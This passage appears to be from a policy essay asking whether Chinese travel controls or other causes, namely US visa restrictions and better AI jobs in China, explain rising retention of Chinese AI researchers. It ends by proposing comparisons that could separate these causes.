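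American policy complicates every version of the critics' claim. The Carnegie Endowment study attributes the rise in Chinese retention to easier job-hunting in China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa restrictions, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, notes that Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and argues that recent policies have reduced the openness that gave the United States its advantage. The Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. American rules could therefore push out enough people to keep returns to China rising, even if the Chinese controls were deterring people from going back.

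Better jobs at home could hide a deterrent effect in the same way. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Ma described the change as both a push and a pull, and credited China with a "formidable" AI industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ten years ago a Chinese researcher who wanted to train leading models had few places to do it in China, but can now earn a good salary doing so in Hangzhou or Beijing, in their own language and near their family.

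To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare people subject to the controls with similar people who are not. American visa rules apply to both a DeepSeek engineer and a robotics engineer in the same city, but only the DeepSeek engineer is likely to need permission to travel. If fewer people came back from abroad to work at AI companies, while the number returning to other fields with similar pay held up, the critics would have a good case. Data on moves between China and countries such as Singapore or Canada would also help, since American visas matter less there. The comparison will be difficult as long as the list is secret, because officials reportedly choose people for their importance, and important people already have more offers from abroad.
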